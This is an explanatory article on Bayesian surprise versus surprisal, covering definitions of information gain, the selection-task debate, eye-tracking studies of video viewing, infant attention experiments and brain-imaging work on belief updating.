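A detective who reads about the alibi and the fingerprint in the same report ends up with the same beliefs as one who reads about them separately, but has no Bayesian surprise. When two pieces of evidence point the same way, the sum of the separate surprises is too small instead of too large. Going from 50% to 90% and then to 99% gives 0.53 + 0.10 = 0.63 bits, but going straight from 50% to 99% gives 0.92 bits. These differences cancel on average, but any particular total depends on how the observer divided up the data.

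Relative entropy does add up over the parts of an unknown, such as the murderer and the weapon, by the same rule as for groups of hypotheses. Bezzi lists this as a weaker form of additivity.

The two measures can also rank observations in opposite orders. Bezzi's example is a *place cell*, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus that fires when the rat is in one part of its environment, called the cell's place field. In a simplified version, the rat is equally likely to be at any of six positions on a track. The cell is silent at five of them, and at the sixth it fires at one of eight equally likely rates. A researcher learns where the rat is and wants to know how fast the cell is firing.

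| What the researcher learns | Probability | Fall in entropy | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rat is in the place field | 1/6 | −1.85 bits | 2.58 bits |
| The rat is somewhere else | 5/6 | 1.15 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Average | | 0.65 bits | 0.65 bits |

If information is measured by the fall in entropy, the place field is the least informative position, because the researcher can predict the cell's silence outside the field exactly but can't predict its firing rate inside it. Relative entropy makes the place field the most informative position, which Bezzi says agrees with the intuition that the cell codes for that position. He concludes that there is "no unique definition" and that researchers should choose a measure to suit their question.

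### The dispute over the selection task

Psychologists had a similar argument about *Wason's selection task*, a test of reasoning. In one version, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A, it has a 2". Only an A without a 2 would break the rule, so the logical choice is the A and the 7. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 2.

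In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people choose the cards with the highest expected information gain, measured as the expected fall in entropy. This can favor the 2 over the 7. Suppose an observer gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated. Suppose also that one card in ten has an A, and that one in ten of the cards without an A has a 2. If letters and numbers are unrelated, one in ten of the cards with an A also has a 2. The expected gains are then 0.76 bits for turning the A, 0.16 for the 2, 0.05 for the 7 and zero for the K. Turning the 7 could refute the rule, but it will probably show a letter other than A, which the observer expects under either hypothesis.

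Evans and Over (1996), in *Rationality in the Selection Task*, objected to measuring information gain as a reduction in uncertainty. For example, if someone's belief in a rule rises from 25% to 75%, she has changed her mind, but the entropy of her beliefs is unchanged, whereas the Bayesian surprise is 0.79 bits.

Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, replied that an equivalent measure answers the objection. Expected relative entropy is one such measure, because relative entropy is never negative for any result and its average for each card equals the average fall in entropy. Replacing one measure with the other therefore changes no prediction about which cards people should turn, so their choices can't show which measure they use, if either. An experiment would have to examine their reactions after they see the result.

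### Which distribution comes first?

Baldi's 2002 formula puts the prior first, as does the 2022 taxonomy by Modirshanechi and colleagues. Baldi wrote that the asymmetry of relative entropy "does not matter in most cases" and that one could remove it by combining the two orders.

He was right about small changes in belief but not about large ones. The table below shows two observers from earlier, one who assigns a probability of 1/1000 to a coin being two-headed and sees 20 tosses, and one who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias.

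| Data | Posterior first | Prior first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 heads, possible two-headed coin | 9.95 bits | 10.02 bits |
| 10 heads and 10 tails, possible two-headed coin | 0.0014 bits | infinite |
| The same, but the suspect coin lands heads 99% of the time | 0.0014 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 100 tosses, half heads, unknown bias | 2.3 bits | 41 bits |
| 1,000 tosses, half heads, unknown bias | 3.9 bits | 438 bits |

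With the prior first, the scrambled sequence is infinitely surprising because it rules out the two-headed coin, to which the observer had given some probability. A single tail would have done the same. Adding the two orders together doesn't help, since the sum is also infinite. If the suspect coin can land tails once in a hundred tosses, the surprise with the prior first is only 0.045 bits, although the observer ends up with almost the same beliefs. A measure this sensitive to the difference between "impossible" and "extremely improbable" is a poor guide to how much she has learned.

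With the posterior first, Bayesian surprise can't become infinite in this way, because Bayes' theorem never raises a probability from zero.

The last two rows show a related problem. Baldi found that the surprise of a batch of data grows in proportion to the number of data points, but this is true only with the prior first. With the posterior first, surprise grows like the logarithm of that number. Logarithmic growth better fits the change in the observer's beliefs, since the last 900 tosses only make a fairly precise estimate of the bias about three times as precise.

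The order also affects the link with surprisal. With the prior first, the formula is

KL(prior‖posterior) = average of −log p(x|θ) under the prior − surprisal

With the prior as the first argument, surprisal is no longer an upper limit on the relative entropy, and the average over possible observations is no longer the mutual information. Someone who wants a warning whenever the data exclude a possibility might still prefer this order, because the relative entropy is then infinite. But it would be infinite whether the excluded possibility had a prior probability of one half or one in a million.

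### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Relative entropy between beliefs is one of many quantities that researchers call surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues collected 18 definitions of surprise, which are variants of ten measures, and sorted the measures into four classes by what each one quantifies.

| Class | What it quantifies | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How unexpected the observation was | Surprisal, state prediction error, absolute error, squared error, unsigned reward prediction error, minimized free energy |
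| Change-point detection | How strongly the observation suggests that the world has changed | Bayes factor surprise |
| Confidence correction | How badly the observation fits beliefs, allowing for confidence in them | Confidence-corrected surprise |
| Information gain | How far the observation moved beliefs or forecasts | Bayesian surprise, postdictive surprise |

There are more definitions than measures mainly because seven of the ten measures have two definitions, one that allows for a sudden change in the world and one that ignores it. Earlier authors divided surprise into "puzzlement" and "enlightenment". Modirshanechi and colleagues keep information gain as enlightenment and split puzzlement into the other three classes.

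Some of these measures differ only in scale. The state prediction error, for example, is 1 − p(x), so it always ranks observations in the same order as surprisal. Modirshanechi and colleagues call such pairs "indistinguishable" because any function of one is also a function of the other, so both can explain a brain signal or a reaction time equally well. Bayesian surprise and surprisal are distinguishable in this sense.

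The names don't follow the classes. Arbital uses "Bayesian surprise" for −log p(x|θ) for a single hypothesis, which is a kind of prediction surprise. Its average under the posterior is the inaccuracy term, the part of surprisal that Itti and Baldi's measure leaves out. Itti and Baldi's formula is also older than the name "Bayesian surprise". Bezzi traces it to the information theorist Robert Fano in 1961, and researchers who study neurons often call it "stimulus specific surprise" or just "surprise".

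### The size, accuracy and value of a change

Bayes' theorem determines how much an observer should change her beliefs, given her prior and the likelihoods. Bayesian surprise measures the size of that change, but not whether it moved her closer to the truth.

Consider again the coin with a 1/1000 chance of having two heads, for which ten heads in a row left the observer at roughly even odds. If it does have two heads, the probability she gives to the truth has grown by a factor of about 506, a gain of 8.98 bits. If it is fair, that probability has fallen from 0.999 to 0.494, a loss of 1.02 bits. She doesn't know which, so she can only average the two with her new probabilities:

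0.506 × 8.98 − 0.494 × 1.02 = 4.05 bits

This average is the Bayesian surprise, her own estimate after seeing the data of how much closer she has come to the truth. The posterior is what she now believes, which is another reason to put it first. The estimate can never be negative, but the actual gain can. If the coin is fair, she has applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but chance results have moved her further from the truth.

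A large change of belief may also be a mistake in reasoning. In the first coin example, with equal priors, one head should produce 0.082 bits of Bayesian surprise. Somebody who became certain after that one head that the coin had two heads would go from a probability of 1/2 to 1, a change of 1 bit. To detect the overreaction, one has to compare this change with the one that Bayes' theorem requires.

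Nor does the size of a change determine its value for a decision. When the probability of the rare disease rises from 0.1% to 10%, the Bayesian surprise is 0.53 bits, but the best guess is still that the patient is healthy. A rise from 40% to 60% gives only 0.12 bits and reverses the best guess. (A doctor might order further tests at 10% anyway, because the cost of missing the disease matters as well as its probability.)

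Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience Matters*, compared four theories of what makes information worth acquiring: information gain, relative entropy, probability gain (the improvement in the chance of a correct guess) and impact, which, like total variation, is based on absolute changes in belief. Existing data on people's choices fitted all four equally well. In their own experiments, people's choices maximized probability gain.

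Researchers have disagreed about whether people *ought* to value information by its use in decisions. Karl Christoph Klauer argued in 1999 that a decision-theoretic account of the selection task was better justified than one based on information gain. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Information gain and decision-theoretic approaches to data selection*, replied that the two were equally well justified. Relative entropy requires only the observer's beliefs, whereas a decision-theoretic measure also requires her possible actions and what each is worth to her.

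Baldi wrote that somebody searching the web for a car might come across a picture of Marilyn Monroe, which is surprising but has little relevance. He suggested measuring relevance by the relative entropy between probabilities over the observer's possible actions before and after the data. The picture would then have low relevance if the searcher was as likely to buy each of the cars as before. Baldi wasn't sure that this solved the problem, because somebody would have to decide which actions to include.

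## Do people look at what would change their beliefs?

People watching a video tend to look at places where simple features, such as color and motion, have just changed unexpectedly. Bayesian surprise predicts their gaze better than chance, but so does surprisal, and neither prediction requires knowing what the viewer believes. Experiments with infants provide more direct evidence that attention follows learning.

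### The eye-tracking experiment

Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people, aged 23 to 32, as they watched video clips. Together, the 50 clips lasted just over 25 minutes, or 46,489 frames, and included crowded outdoor scenes, video games, news, sports and commercials. Four people watched each clip. In total, the viewers made 10,192 *saccades*, quick jumps of the eyes from one place to another.

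Itti and Baldi then compared six metrics as predictors of where the saccades landed. Each metric gave a value to every place on the screen at every moment. Three used only the current frame: the variance of brightness in a small patch, the density of edges, and the entropy of the patch's pixel values. The other three also responded to change: motion, saliency (how much of an outlier a place is), and Bayesian surprise.

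At the start of each saccade, Itti and Baldi looked up the metric's value at the place where the eye was about to land, and at a place chosen uniformly at random. If a metric is useless, both kinds of place have the same distribution of values. They scored each metric by the relative entropy between the two distributions. (This is a separate use of relative entropy, with no connection to anybody's beliefs.)

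### From video to surprise

The surprise metric starts with 72 simulated feature detectors, which respond to color, orientation, motion and similar properties. For each detector and each part of the image, the model represents the belief about the average response as a gamma distribution over Poisson rates, as described earlier. Every new frame updates all 432,000 of these distributions, 6,000 per detector. The surprise at each place is the relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one.

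This is why a blinking light soon stops being surprising. In the earlier example of a detector with a forgetting factor of 0.95, a jump from 10 counts per frame to 30 gave a surprise of 0.90 nats. If a blinking light keeps the response at 30, the surprise falls to 0.11 nats after 14 frames and to about 0.02 after 30 frames, or half a second of video. A metric that measures flicker directly would stay high, and an outlier detector would still pick out the light from its unchanging background.

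Random pixels keep the entropy of every patch high, but the surprise they cause fades in the same way, because the model's beliefs are about each detector's average response, not the color of each pixel.

### Results

Bayesian surprise scored highest of the six metrics. Its score was nearly 20% above that of saliency, which came second, and 60% above that of entropy, the best of the three metrics that used only the current frame. A map made from the gaze of the other three viewers scored higher than all six, which gives an idea of how much the metrics could still improve.

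Viewers made 72% of their saccades to places more surprising than average. The surprise maps had a few high values and many low ones, so fewer than half of random targets would normally be more surprising than average. The figure rose from 72% to 76% for saccades on which at least two viewers agreed, 80% for at least three, and 84% for the 2,951 saccades on which all four agreed.

This experiment doesn't really test whether Bayesian surprise attracts gaze more strongly than Shannon information does, although *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites it as evidence that it does. The entropy metric describes how varied the pixels of one patch are within one frame, whereas surprisal would measure how improbable the patch was, given what came before. Itti and Baldi calculated an observer's Bayesian surprise, but none of the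 six metrics was the same observer's surprisal.

The model's beliefs also differ from the viewer's. When a newsreader announces an election result, a viewer's beliefs may change a great deal while the picture hardly changes. A cut to another camera may tell her nothing new, even though it alters most of the picture. Itti and Baldi wrote that the metric did not cover their observers' high-level beliefs, and in the 2009 version of the paper they called it "a low-level, sensory form of surprise". They also noted that viewers might agree on a target because it looked distinctive, because it interested them, or both. Someone who runs into view excites the motion detectors, but viewers may look at her because she is a person.

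### The pull of the center

Another problem is that people tend to look at the middle of a screen, whatever is on it. Uniformly random targets fall near the edges much more often than human gaze does, so a metric can score well just by having low values there.

Zhang, Tong and Cottrell (2009), in *SUNDAy*, showed how large this effect was in Itti and Baldi's own data. They tried a "metric" that ignored the video completely, a bell-shaped bump in the center of the screen. They had fitted it to the gaze of people looking at still images in another study. It scored 0.441, against 0.133 for Bayesian surprise. (Itti and Baldi had reported a higher score for surprise because they took the largest value in a small window around each target. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised all the scores without changing their conclusions.)

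Even small choices about the edges mattered. When Zhang and colleagues set an 8-pixel border to zero, the score of their own metric rose from 0.100 to 0.181. Depending on the border, they could have reported that their metric was worse or better than Bayesian surprise. That makes it hard to put much weight on the original 20% lead over saliency.

They then replaced the random targets with places where people had looked in other frames of the same clip. These places are as central as the real targets, so a fixed bump scores zero. The table also gives the *ROC area*, the probability that a place where somebody looked has a higher value than a comparison place. An area of 0.5 is chance level.

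| Predictor | Score, random targets | ROC area, random targets | Score, gaze from other frames | ROC area, gaze from other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bump | 0.441 | 0.764 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.133 | 0.647 | 0.034 | 0.581 |
| Zhang and colleagues' metric | 0.100 to 0.181 | 0.626 to 0.660 | 0.041 | 0.582 |

Bayesian surprise still beats chance after this correction, but only slightly. The correction is probably too strict, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because camera operators put interesting things in the center, so people look there partly because of what is shown. The test also requires a metric to predict *when* people will look at a place, which is harder than predicting where they will look.

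### Saliency as surprisal

The metric that Zhang and colleagues proposed is surprisal. They began with a different purpose for vision, which was to find things that matter for survival, such as food and predators. They called these things targets, and defined the saliency of a place as the probability that it contains a target, given the features F seen there and the location L. If features and location are independent, both in general and when a target is present, Bayes' theorem gives

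log saliency = −log p(F) + log p(F|target) + log p(target|L)

The second term describes what targets look like, and the third where they tend to be. A person who is just looking around has no particular target in mind, so Zhang and colleagues dropped both terms. This leaves −log p(F), the surprisal of the features, which they call "self-information". They admit the independence assumption is unwarranted but use it for simplicity.

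Zhang and colleagues based the probabilities on past experience, not on the current video. They measured 75 features in about two hours of nature documentaries and fitted a fixed distribution to each one. This can explain why people find a tilted bar among vertical ones more easily than a vertical bar among tilted ones. In a model that uses only the current image, the odd bar stands out equally in both cases, but when the probabilities come from past experience, they can be lower for tilted bars. The fixed distributions also save computing time. Their program took minutes to process a clip of about 500 frames, while the Bayesian surprise program took hours.

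Surprisal and Bayesian surprise should give very different predictions for a screen of static. Zhang and colleagues' metric never updates its probabilities, so random flicker that was rare in the documentaries would stay salient for as long as it lasted. Their filters make unchanging parts of a scene lose saliency, but static changes constantly. Bayesian surprise predicts that viewers will lose interest. The two nearly equal scores on Itti and Baldi's clips therefore show only that these clips did little to separate the measures, not that the measures are interchangeable. The programs also used different filters, so the comparison couldn't have isolated the effect of the measure. Zhang and colleagues thought the right approach might combine long experience with recent history.

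### Later comparisons

Researchers have since made it standard practice to correct for viewers' tendency to look at the center of the screen. *Analysis of scores, datasets, and models in visual saliency prediction* (Borji, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2013), which Itti co-wrote, treated this tendency as a confounding factor and used a corrected ROC area to compare 32 models. *Dynamic Whitening Saliency* (Leborán, García-Díaz and colleagues, 2017) introduced a new video model and tested it against nine others. According to the results that CITIUS, a Spanish research center, has posted for its set of 72 videos, the team's own model came first, Zhang and colleagues' surprisal metric fourth and Bayesian surprise fifth. Predictions based on where other viewers looked beat all ten models.

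Most current models are neural networks, and their results raise a more basic doubt about how much gaze depends on change. *Moving Forward with Video Saliency* (2026) tested 13 of them on LEDOV, a collection of videos with recorded gaze. On its scale, 0% is a prediction from the center alone and 100% is a gold standard. The strongest model with access to earlier frames scored 75%, but a baseline that used only static features scored 56%. A model that handles each frame separately can't calculate how surprising a change is, because it has no earlier belief to compare with the new one.

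In 2005, metrics that used a single frame did much worse than those that responded to change. But the single-frame metrics measured only brightness, edges and pixel entropy, so they missed much of what a still picture can contain. *Moving Forward with Video Saliency* does report clear effects of earlier frames on gaze, but these are rare in LEDOV, and the paper calls for a test set with more dynamic videos.

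### Choosing the next place to look

Itti and Baldi's metric measured surprise that the video had already caused. A viewer who chooses where to look in order to learn would instead look where the expected information gain is highest.

Mirza and colleagues tested whether people choose in this way. Their 22 participants had to classify scenes on a two-by-two grid as "flee", "feed" or "wait". Every scene contained a bird. A cat beside the bird meant "flee", a seed beside it meant "feed", and a seed diagonally opposite meant "wait". A dot hid the content of each square until the participant looked at it. The computer could flip the scene left to right or top to bottom, so the bird might be in any corner.

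Suppose a participant finds the bird in the first square and still thinks the three categories equally likely.

| Next square | What it could show | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the bird | Cat, seed or nothing | 1.58 bits |
| Diagonally opposite | Seed or nothing | 0.92 bits |
| Directly above or below the bird | Nothing | 0 bits |

Participants could answer the question by looking only at the square beside the bird. They had good reason to find it, because they won two points for a correct answer, lost four for a wrong one, and faced an increasing penalty for each square they looked at.

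Mirza and colleagues fitted two models to the sequence of squares that each person looked at. Both included preferences for being right and being quick, and allowed for habits such as going around the grid clockwise. Only one also included a preference for expected information gain, and that model explained the data better for every participant, with a total advantage of about 888 in log evidence. The two most common habits, a clockwise route and a reading-like order, matched 42% and 47% of the trials, though a short sequence can match several habits at once. People who relied less on habit classified the scenes more accurately.

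This is good evidence that people use what they know to choose where to look, at least when doing so benefits them. But it can't show that they prefer information gain to unpredictability. Each possible scene determines exactly what is in each square, so somebody who always looked at the least predictable square would make the same choices. An experiment could distinguish the two preferences by adding a square whose content changed at random and was unrelated to the category. Mirza and colleagues mention the lack of such distractors as a limitation. It matters because people who explore freely are sometimes drawn to random outcomes.

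### Infants and the "Goldilocks" effect

Infants look away when they lose interest, so researchers can study their attention without giving them instructions or points. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) used this to test how predictable infants like events to be. In the first experiment, 42 infants aged seven or eight months watched a cartoon box open repeatedly. The probability that a toy was inside varied from one box to the next. A sequence ended when the infant looked away for one second.

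Kidd and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner who started from a uniform prior and learned like the observer of the coin of unknown bias. Infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, a probability of 0.42. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.049). It was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes.

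We can also use the formula for the coin to calculate the ideal learner's Bayesian surprise for each event. After ten openings of the box, the values are as follows.

| Toy present so far | Next opening | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times out of 10 | Present | 0.13 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 5 times out of 10 | Present | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 10 times out of 10 | Absent | 3.58 bits | 0.55 bits |

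The surprisal of the event in the middle row is close to the level at which infants are least likely to look away. The toy's sudden absence changes the learner's beliefs almost ten times as much, yet infants are more likely to look away from an event that improbable. This doesn't fit the simple idea that infants watch whatever changes their beliefs most. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a very improbable event may take too much effort to encode, or may be a sign that the sequence is not worth trying to learn.

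The result also does not fit a long random sequence very well. If the toy is present half the time, each opening has a surprisal of about 1 bit however long the sequence continues, so infants who simply prefer intermediate surprisal should keep watching. After 100 openings, however, the Bayesian surprise of another one is only 0.007 bits, so infants who care about learning should have looked away.

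de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, compared the two explanations more directly. Eight-month-olds saw a shape appear in the center of a screen and then in one of four corners. In each sequence the shape favored one corner, where it appeared 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. The researchers entered surprisal, information gain and the overall predictability of the sequence into one statistical model, which also allowed for the passage of time. Infants looked longer when a trial offered more information gain (p = 0.002), and surprisal made no significant difference (p = 0.37). They also looked longer in less predictable sequences.

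An earlier experiment by Francesco Poli and colleagues also found that information gain was the best predictor, and that surprisal and predictability had smaller effects. Many of the same infants took part in both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

"Information gain" in these studies differs from Bayesian surprise. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, which uses the same kind of task, gives the formula, which is postdictive surprise applied to the learner's forecasts of the corner. On the first trial, the forecast for the corner where the shape appears rises from 25% to 40%, and the information gain is 0.08 bits. The Bayesian surprise is 0.44 bits, because it measures the change in the learner's beliefs about the hidden probabilities of the corners. Both quantities shrink as the learner becomes more certain, so they probably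 rank most trials in a similar order, but the experiments did not compare them.

All these calculations also use the beliefs of an ideal learner, because infants can't say what they expect. Older children can, and *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* reports an experiment in which elementary-school children learned about water displacement. The researchers modeled each child's own beliefs and measured how her pupils responded to the results, rather than where she looked. The pupil response was related to the relative entropy between her beliefs before and after a result, but only if she had made an explicit prediction first.

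## Does the brain respond differently to improbable events and to belief-changing ones?

In several experiments, activity in one brain region varied with an event's surprisal, while activity in another varied with how much the event changed the participant's beliefs. But the regions differ from task to task, and the results depend on what researchers assume the participant believes.

### Why many tasks cannot separate the two measures

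A standard experiment on surprise is the *oddball task*, in which participants hear the same tone repeatedly, with an occasional different one. Suppose a participant's memory always holds the equivalent of 20 tones, and she gives the rare tone a probability of 0.2. The formula for a coin of unknown bias gives the rare tone a surprisal of 2.32 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.14 bits, compared with 0.32 bits and 0.009 bits for the common tone. Both measures are higher for the rare tone, so a stronger brain response to it is consistent with either.

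Playing more tones would not help distinguish a response to Bayesian surprise from a response to surprisal. If the listener's memory has a fixed length, the Bayesian surprise of a tone depends only on the probability she gave it and rises as that probability falls. Surprisal does too, so any response that grows with one also grows with the other.

In the terms of Modirshanechi and colleagues, the two measures are *indistinguishable* in this task. The exact condition for any two measures, S and S′, is that there is a strictly increasing function f such that

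S = f(S′), for every belief the observer might hold and every observation

No recording can then favor either measure unless the researcher restricts the formula for predicting the brain signal, for example to a straight line. Observations with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits but state prediction errors, 1 − p(x), of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A signal that rises in equal steps fits a straight line against surprisal better, but the better fit shows only the shape of the curve. A rank correlation gives the two measures the same score because it uses only the order of the values.

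Surprisal and Bayesian surprise generally do not vary independently. To separate them, an experiment must include events that are improbable but give participants no reason to change their beliefs.

### Outliers that participants know to ignore

O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, created such events by telling participants which ones to ignore. Seventeen people looked at a cross in the middle of a screen and then moved their eyes as fast as they could to a dot on a circle around it. For a run of 10 to 20 trials, most dots appeared in roughly the same direction. Then the dots changed color to signal a new run in an unrelated direction. On a quarter of trials the dot was gray and could appear anywhere on the circle. Participants knew that gray dots did not help predict later ones.

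A gray dot and the first dot of a new run were both likely to appear in an unexpected place, and people's eyes took longer to reach them. But only a new run gave participants a reason to change their expectations, and they seem to have changed them only then. On the trial after a gray dot, their eyes took 408 milliseconds to reach the target, close to the 402 milliseconds for ordinary trials. If they had started to expect dots near the gray one, they should have been slower.

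The researchers then ran a Bayesian learner on the same sequence of dots. The learner ignored the gray dots and went back to a flat prior at the start of each run. The researchers called its surprisal "surprise" and the relative entropy between its old and new forecasts "updating". The latter is postdictive surprise, not Bayesian surprise. The squared correlation between the two measures was only 0.15, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately.

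They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Surprisal was associated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, near the top and back of the head, with a peak Z-score of 4.8. Updating was associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, with a peak Z-score of 3.1. These scores measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. In an anatomically defined part of the anterior cingulate, updating had a significant effect (p = 0.015) and surprisal did not (p = 0.61).

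Parietal activity was higher on trials when the eyes were slow to move, and O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that it reflects replanning an eye movement. Cingulate activity showed no such relationship. The review *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* cites the experiment as evidence that this region does more than respond to difficult trials.

Participants' pupils also reacted differently to the two quantities. They widened after improbable dots and, slightly later, became relatively smaller when the learner's forecasts changed. A second experiment with 18 people found the same pattern in a task that required no eye movements.

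However, part of the cingulate response could be a reaction to the rarer color, because the researchers calculated surprisal from location alone. A new color appeared on about one trial in 15, a surprisal of 3.9 bits, whereas gray appeared on one in four, a surprisal of 2 bits. The researchers found that an unexpected gray color did not by itself slow the eyes, but this doesn't rule out a brain response to new colors.

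The parietal result is ambiguous for a different reason. Modirshanechi and colleagues list this task among those that can't separate surprisal from Bayes factor surprise, so activity in the parietal cortex may have varied with either one.

### Cues that are sometimes irrelevant

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Dolan (2016), in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, used a task in which the same outcome could be informative or uninformative. On each trial, 27 participants saw a shape and heard a tone, and then won or lost a small amount of money. Each shape and each tone predicted either a win or a loss, but only one of the two senses was relevant at any time. The relevant cue was right 90% of the time, and the relevant sense switched five or six times in a session of 60 trials. After each outcome, participants rated how sure they were about which sense was currently relevant.

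If the shape and the tone are both good, a loss is improbable whichever sense matters, so the participant learns nothing from it about which one does. If only one is good, the outcome is evidence that one sense matters rather than the other. The table gives the values for a participant who is 90% sure that shapes matter.

| Shape and tone | Outcome | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
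| Both good | Loss | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Both good | Win | 0.15 bits | 0 bits |
| Good shape, bad tone | Loss | 2.47 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Good shape, bad tone | Win | 0.29 bits | 0.10 bits |

The most improbable outcome leaves the observer's beliefs unchanged, as in Itti and Baldi's example of data that are improbable under both hypotheses. The cues agreed on half of the trials.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues fitted a Bayesian observer to each person's ratings and calculated both measures for every trial. Unlike O'Reilly and colleagues, they used the relative entropy between beliefs about the hypotheses. This measure correlated with activity in midbrain areas rich in cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine (peak T = 6.24). Midbrain activity also predicted changes in people's ratings beyond those the model predicted. Larger changes of belief required more button presses on the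 rating scale, so the analysis accounted for the number of presses.

Surprisal correlated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate and the neighboring pre-supplementary motor area (peak T = 4.86). O'Reilly and colleagues had linked almost the same region to belief updating.

### Dopamine and changes of belief

Neuroscientists have long linked dopamine to errors in predicting reward. In the task with shapes and tones, a win and a loss can be equally informative, so researchers can separate changes of belief from reward. In *Dopaminergic basis for signalling belief updates, but not surprise* (2018), Nour, Dahoun and colleagues repeated the task with 39 people and also measured their dopamine systems.

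Bayesian surprise was again associated with activity in the midbrain, and also in the ventral striatum, a deep part of the forebrain that receives dopamine from the midbrain (peak T = 6.88). Surprisal had no detectable effect in either region. A direct comparison confirmed that both regions responded more strongly to Bayesian surprise than to surprisal. This is better evidence of a difference than detecting one effect but not the other.

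fMRI does not measure dopamine, so the researchers also used positron emission tomography, with a radioactive tracer that binds to a type of dopamine receptor. In the midbrain, these receptors mostly inhibit dopamine cells. Among the 36 people who had this scan, those with more available receptors in the midbrain showed a weaker response there to changes of belief (rank correlation −0.43). Seventeen of them had another scan after taking dexamphetamine, a stimulant that raises dopamine levels. People in whom the drug released more dopamine in the striatum had a weaker ventral striatal response to changes of belief (−0.71, 95% confidence interval −0.89 to −0.34).

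These correlations compare people with one another, so they do not show that a burst of dopamine accompanies each change of belief. Nour and colleagues suggest that people whose striatum releases more dopamine under the drug also have more spontaneous dopamine activity without it, and that this activity would mask brief signals. They note that nobody has tested this.

The title's "but not surprise" is also less certain for dopamine than for midbrain activity. In a region of the medial prefrontal cortex, the response to surprisal had a correlation of −0.45 with drug-induced dopamine release. This wasn't significant (p = 0.07), but it was as large as the midbrain correlation, which was measured in twice as many people.

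The participants were healthy, but some reported more paranoid thoughts than others on a questionnaire. Those who reported more showed a smaller difference between their belief changes after informative and uninformative outcomes (−0.32, p = 0.04). This fits a theory of psychosis in which people find meaning in irrelevant events. However, paranoia scores were not related to the midbrain or striatal responses, so the study does not connect the behavior to the brain signal.

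### Different regions in different tasks

| Study | Activity linked to surprisal | Activity linked to changes of belief or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| O’Reilly and colleagues | Posterior parietal cortex | Anterior cingulate, pre-supplementary motor area |
| Schwartenbeck and colleagues | Dorsal anterior cingulate, pre-supplementary motor area | Midbrain |
| Nour and colleagues | Pre-supplementary motor area, anterior insula, parts of the parietal cortex | Midbrain, ventral striatum, anterior cingulate, pre-supplementary motor area, parts of the parietal cortex |

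The link between the midbrain and changes of belief is the most consistent result, but both studies that found it used the same task. The medial frontal cortex has been linked to both surprisal and belief updating. The peak for updating in O'Reilly and colleagues' data is only about 15 millimeters from the peak for surprisal in Schwartenbeck and colleagues' data, and Nour and colleagues found that the two measures overlapped in this area. Researchers therefore can't tell from activity there whether someone has just changed a belief.

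*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that another imaging study linked the dorsal anterior cingulate to surprise and found no region that responded only to updating. That study compared contexts in which improbable outcomes called for different amounts of learning. Its results may differ from those of O'Reilly and colleagues because its outliers looked like any other outcome, whereas their gray dots were obviously irrelevant. If people have to work out whether an outlier matters, they may start to revise their beliefs before deciding not to.

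The brain's response to surprise also depends on the task. In *Neural and behavioural differences in multisensory statistical and reinforcement learning*, a study of children, a surprise signal affected activity in the angular gyrus, a part of the parietal cortex, when the children had to recognize matches but not when they had to choose between options.

Some apparent conflicts between studies may come from the choice of hypotheses. In *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, 29 people bet on whether the second of two cards would be higher or lower than the first. Activity in the insula and striatum correlated with the surprisal of the result, whereas Nour and colleagues linked the ventral striatum to changes of belief. These findings may be compatible, because a player wondering whether she will win has two hypotheses, winning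 and losing, each of which fully determines the result. Her Bayesian surprise then equals her surprisal, as with Levy's complete sentences, so the striatal response could reflect either one.

### Two waves on the scalp

Electrodes on the scalp locate brain activity poorly but can time it to within milliseconds. Researchers most often connect surprise with the *P300*, a positive voltage wave that peaks roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds after an event and is larger for less expected events. Its earlier part, the P3a, is strongest toward the front of the head, and its later part, the P3b, is strongest further back. According to Gómez, Arjona and colleagues (2026), in *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding*, damage to the frontal lobe reduces the P3a but not the P3b, so the two are at least partly separate processes.

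The best-known attempt to match the P3a and P3b to the two measures used an urn-ball task, in which participants see balls drawn from a hidden urn and infer which kind of urn it is. Kolossa (2015), in *A Computational Analysis of the Bayesian Brain*, describes how he and his colleagues calculated both measures for a Bayesian observer and compared how well each explained trial-to-trial changes in the size of the P300. Bayesian surprise explained the P3a better, while surprisal explained the P3b better. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* also links the frontal part of the wave to Bayesian surprise. An earlier experiment by Mars and colleagues treated the P300 as a single wave and found that surprisal explained it better than relative entropy did.

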